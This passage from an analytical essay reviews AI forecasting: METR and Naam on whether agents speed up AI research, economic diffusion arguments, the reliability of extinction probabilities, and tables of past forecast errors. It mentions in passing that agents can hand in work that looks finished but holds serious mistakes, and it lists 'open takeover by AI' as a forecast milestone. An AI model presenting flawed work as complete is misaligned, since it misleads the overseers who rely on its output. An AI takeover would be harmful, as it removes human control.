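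Time spent checking could wipe out this gain. If checking takes an hour and a half instead, the average is 3.1 hours and the agent saves nothing. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes. OpenAI's researchers evidently still find them worth using, since by mid-October more than two thirds of them were running at least four agents at once, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

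Another difference is that METR studied Anthropic, while Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google. According to the same article, OpenAI's version of Epoch's index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch measures for the whole frontier, but far from double. Anthropic may have been further behind, and Naam attributes much of its acceleration to catching up. METR also notes that the earlier growth rate it used for comparison may have been unusually low, Infobae reports.

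Neither side can settle the question with public evidence. Naam says Anthropic was irresponsible to make METR remove its most compelling evidence, and METR says that much of what it removed had more than one plausible interpretation. METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August and concluded that it understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If Anthropic published success rates by length of task, as OpenAI has, outsiders could check whether its agents are more dependable or its researchers have just found better ways to use undependable ones.

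For now, Naam has given good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job a company can delegate to AI. His data are weaker evidence against a speed-up in AI research, because they don't measure how fast the models improve.

### From ability to economic effect

Forecasts often assume that once AI can do a job, companies will soon use it for that job. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. They expect the last step to take decades, as it did with electricity, which brought factories little benefit until owners redesigned them around electric motors.

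Narayanan and Kapoor argue that tests also overstate how useful a system will be. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in American hospitals did well in its developer's evaluation but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Many people can also use a system without using it much. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, although it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

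People who expect rapid change reply that AI companies can use new models in their own research without a regulator's approval or a retrained workforce, so AI could speed up its own development long before hospitals adopt it. In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the people behind *AI 2027* published a joint list of points they agreed on, including that AI would remain a normal technology until something like strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it soon. Their dispute is therefore partly about whether strong AGI is close.

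Spending on AI has grown faster than the comparison with electricity would suggest. Wiblin calculates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700% in the six months to July 2026. That can't last, because Anthropic's growth, if it continued, would push its revenue above the world's present output in early 2028. The AI industry was also still small relative to the work it might replace, with yearly revenue of a little over $50 billion, less than 0.1% of the roughly $60 trillion that the world's workers earn.

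Revenue shows that customers find the tools useful, but not how much more they produce with them. Wiblin describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and a real shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The models still struggle with this kind of work, where Narayanan and Kapoor would expect slow change. So far their account fits the wider economy better than AI companies and software development. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects something in between, with AI assisting 18% of American working hours in 2030, at least five times the 2024 share.

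### Probabilities for events without precedent

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued, in a 2024 essay, that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Such an estimate could be based on how often similar events have happened, or on a well-tested theory of what causes them. Astronomers have both for asteroid impacts, but nobody has either for an AI catastrophe, so forecasters rely on their own judgement, and a percentage makes that judgement look more exact than it is.

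They add that nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at rare events. If the true chance of something is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, she is wrong by a factor of ten, but on average this worsens her Brier score by less than 0.0001, too little to affect her ranking in a tournament. An observer would need thousands of similar questions to tell her apart from a forecaster who correctly said 0.1%. A superforecaster's record on elections is therefore little help in deciding whether to trust her 0.38% over an expert's 3%.

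Forecasters have a good reply to part of this, which is that elections and wars are also one-off events, and some people's probabilities for them match how often they happen. Scott Alexander defended such probabilities in a 2024 post, arguing that a number communicates a belief more clearly than a word like "unlikely". Officials also have to judge the risk, because a government that does nothing about it is treating it as small enough to ignore.

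But the reply works best for probabilities between about 5% and 95%, where forecasters can build a track record. It doesn't justify an estimate as low as 0.38%. Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe also vary widely between groups and with the wording of the question.

How much this matters depends on the policy. Requiring companies to report serious accidents is cheap enough to be worthwhile whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%, so officials don't need to know which is right. A ban on training larger models would be very expensive, and someone might support it at 3% but oppose it at 0.38%. The case for the ban therefore depends on an estimate nobody can check. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make society more resilient whichever view of AI turns out to be right. The Forecasting Research Institute is instead looking for earlier warning signs, replacing one question about 2100 with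 several that people can score in 2030.

### AGI and the community's outlook

Asking when AGI will arrive assumes that it is an event people could recognise. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this assumption too. They see no level of AI ability at which large effects would suddenly follow, because companies would still have to build products and persuade people to use them. The first nuclear test, by contrast, was a clear milestone because the bomb's power was obvious at once.

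Several forecasters have moved away from the term "general AI". The AI Futures Project forecasts an automated coder, a milestone that outsiders can't observe but a company's staff could recognise. Mowshowitz distinguishes between the first system with a given ability, its first physical effects, the point after which people can no longer change course, and an open takeover by AI. These approaches are an improvement, though news reports still tend to treat the different dates as one. Metaculus's crowd continues to forecast "general AI", despite the problems with its definition.

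A broader complaint is that forecasters took their questions from a particular philosophy. In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, traced the pursuit of AGI to a group of movements that includes effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be a leading moral priority. They argued that people in these movements concentrate on speculative catastrophes and neglect the harm AI does to people now.

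The groups' choice of questions supports part of this claim. A field that began with concerns about wages or policing would probably not have asked 169 people to spend four months forecasting the risk of human extinction by 2100. The questions have broadened recently. The Forecasting Research Institute now asks about jobs, disease and life satisfaction, and surveys economists. The shared outlook may still affect estimates of danger, as the answers of Samotsvety's members from outside effective altruism suggested. But people outside the movement also worry about extinction. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10%.

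### Which way past forecasts were wrong

| Forecast | Subject | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Growth in effective compute | Too slow |
| AI researchers, 2022 | When AI would write simple Python code | Too slow |
| Superforecasters and experts, 2022 | Benchmark scores and a mathematics Olympiad gold medal | Too slow |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 2025 | Programming and mathematics benchmarks | Too slow |
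| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | AI investment in 2025 | Too slow |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Overall pace of progress | Somewhat too fast |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | How much AI would speed up research by early 2026 | Too fast |

According to 80,000 Hours, researchers in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python programs around 2027, but it could do so by 2023 or 2024. Forecasting errors on compute, spending and benchmarks have nearly all been in the same direction.

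*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated progress, most of all how much AI would help researchers. Together, these errors suggest that people underestimate what AI can do on tests and overestimate how quickly this makes it useful at work, which would support Naam's view. But if METR's November estimate is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and the earlier grade was low partly because outsiders couldn't see inside the companies.

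These slow forecasts may share a single cause, such as failing to expect how much companies would spend on compute. They would then be one mistake that many people made, and moving every forecast earlier to correct for it could overshoot once spending slows. The Metaculus crowd may already have overshot. In 2020 its median date for AGI was 50 years away. By early 2025 it was about five years away, and over the following year the crowd moved that date two years later.

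### How far the groups disagree

The forecasting groups share data and donors but do not agree on when AGI will arrive. 80,000 Hours compared three forecasts that used the same four-part definition of AGI and found the year by which each gave it a 25% chance of arriving.

| Forecasters | When they forecast | Year with a 25% chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus crowd | January 2025 | 2027 |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | About 2029 |
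| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | 2047 |

Different definitions can't explain this 20-year gap. Timing explains part of it, because the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out, but Samotsvety answered only a few months later.

The gap has not closed since. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel forecast AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century, while the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The panel used a much more demanding definition and answered before METR reported on Anthropic, so the true disagreement is smaller than 23 years, though still large. Epoch's current and former researchers also disagree with one another, though they have worked from the same data.

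These differences count against the charge that a closed community repeats its own beliefs. But they don't test the groups' shared assumptions, because two forecasters can use the same index and disagree only about how much ability AGI requires. If high benchmark scores turn out to be a poor guide to performance in real work, the earliest forecasts will be the most wrong, but forecasters who gave later dates won't necessarily have been right for good reasons.
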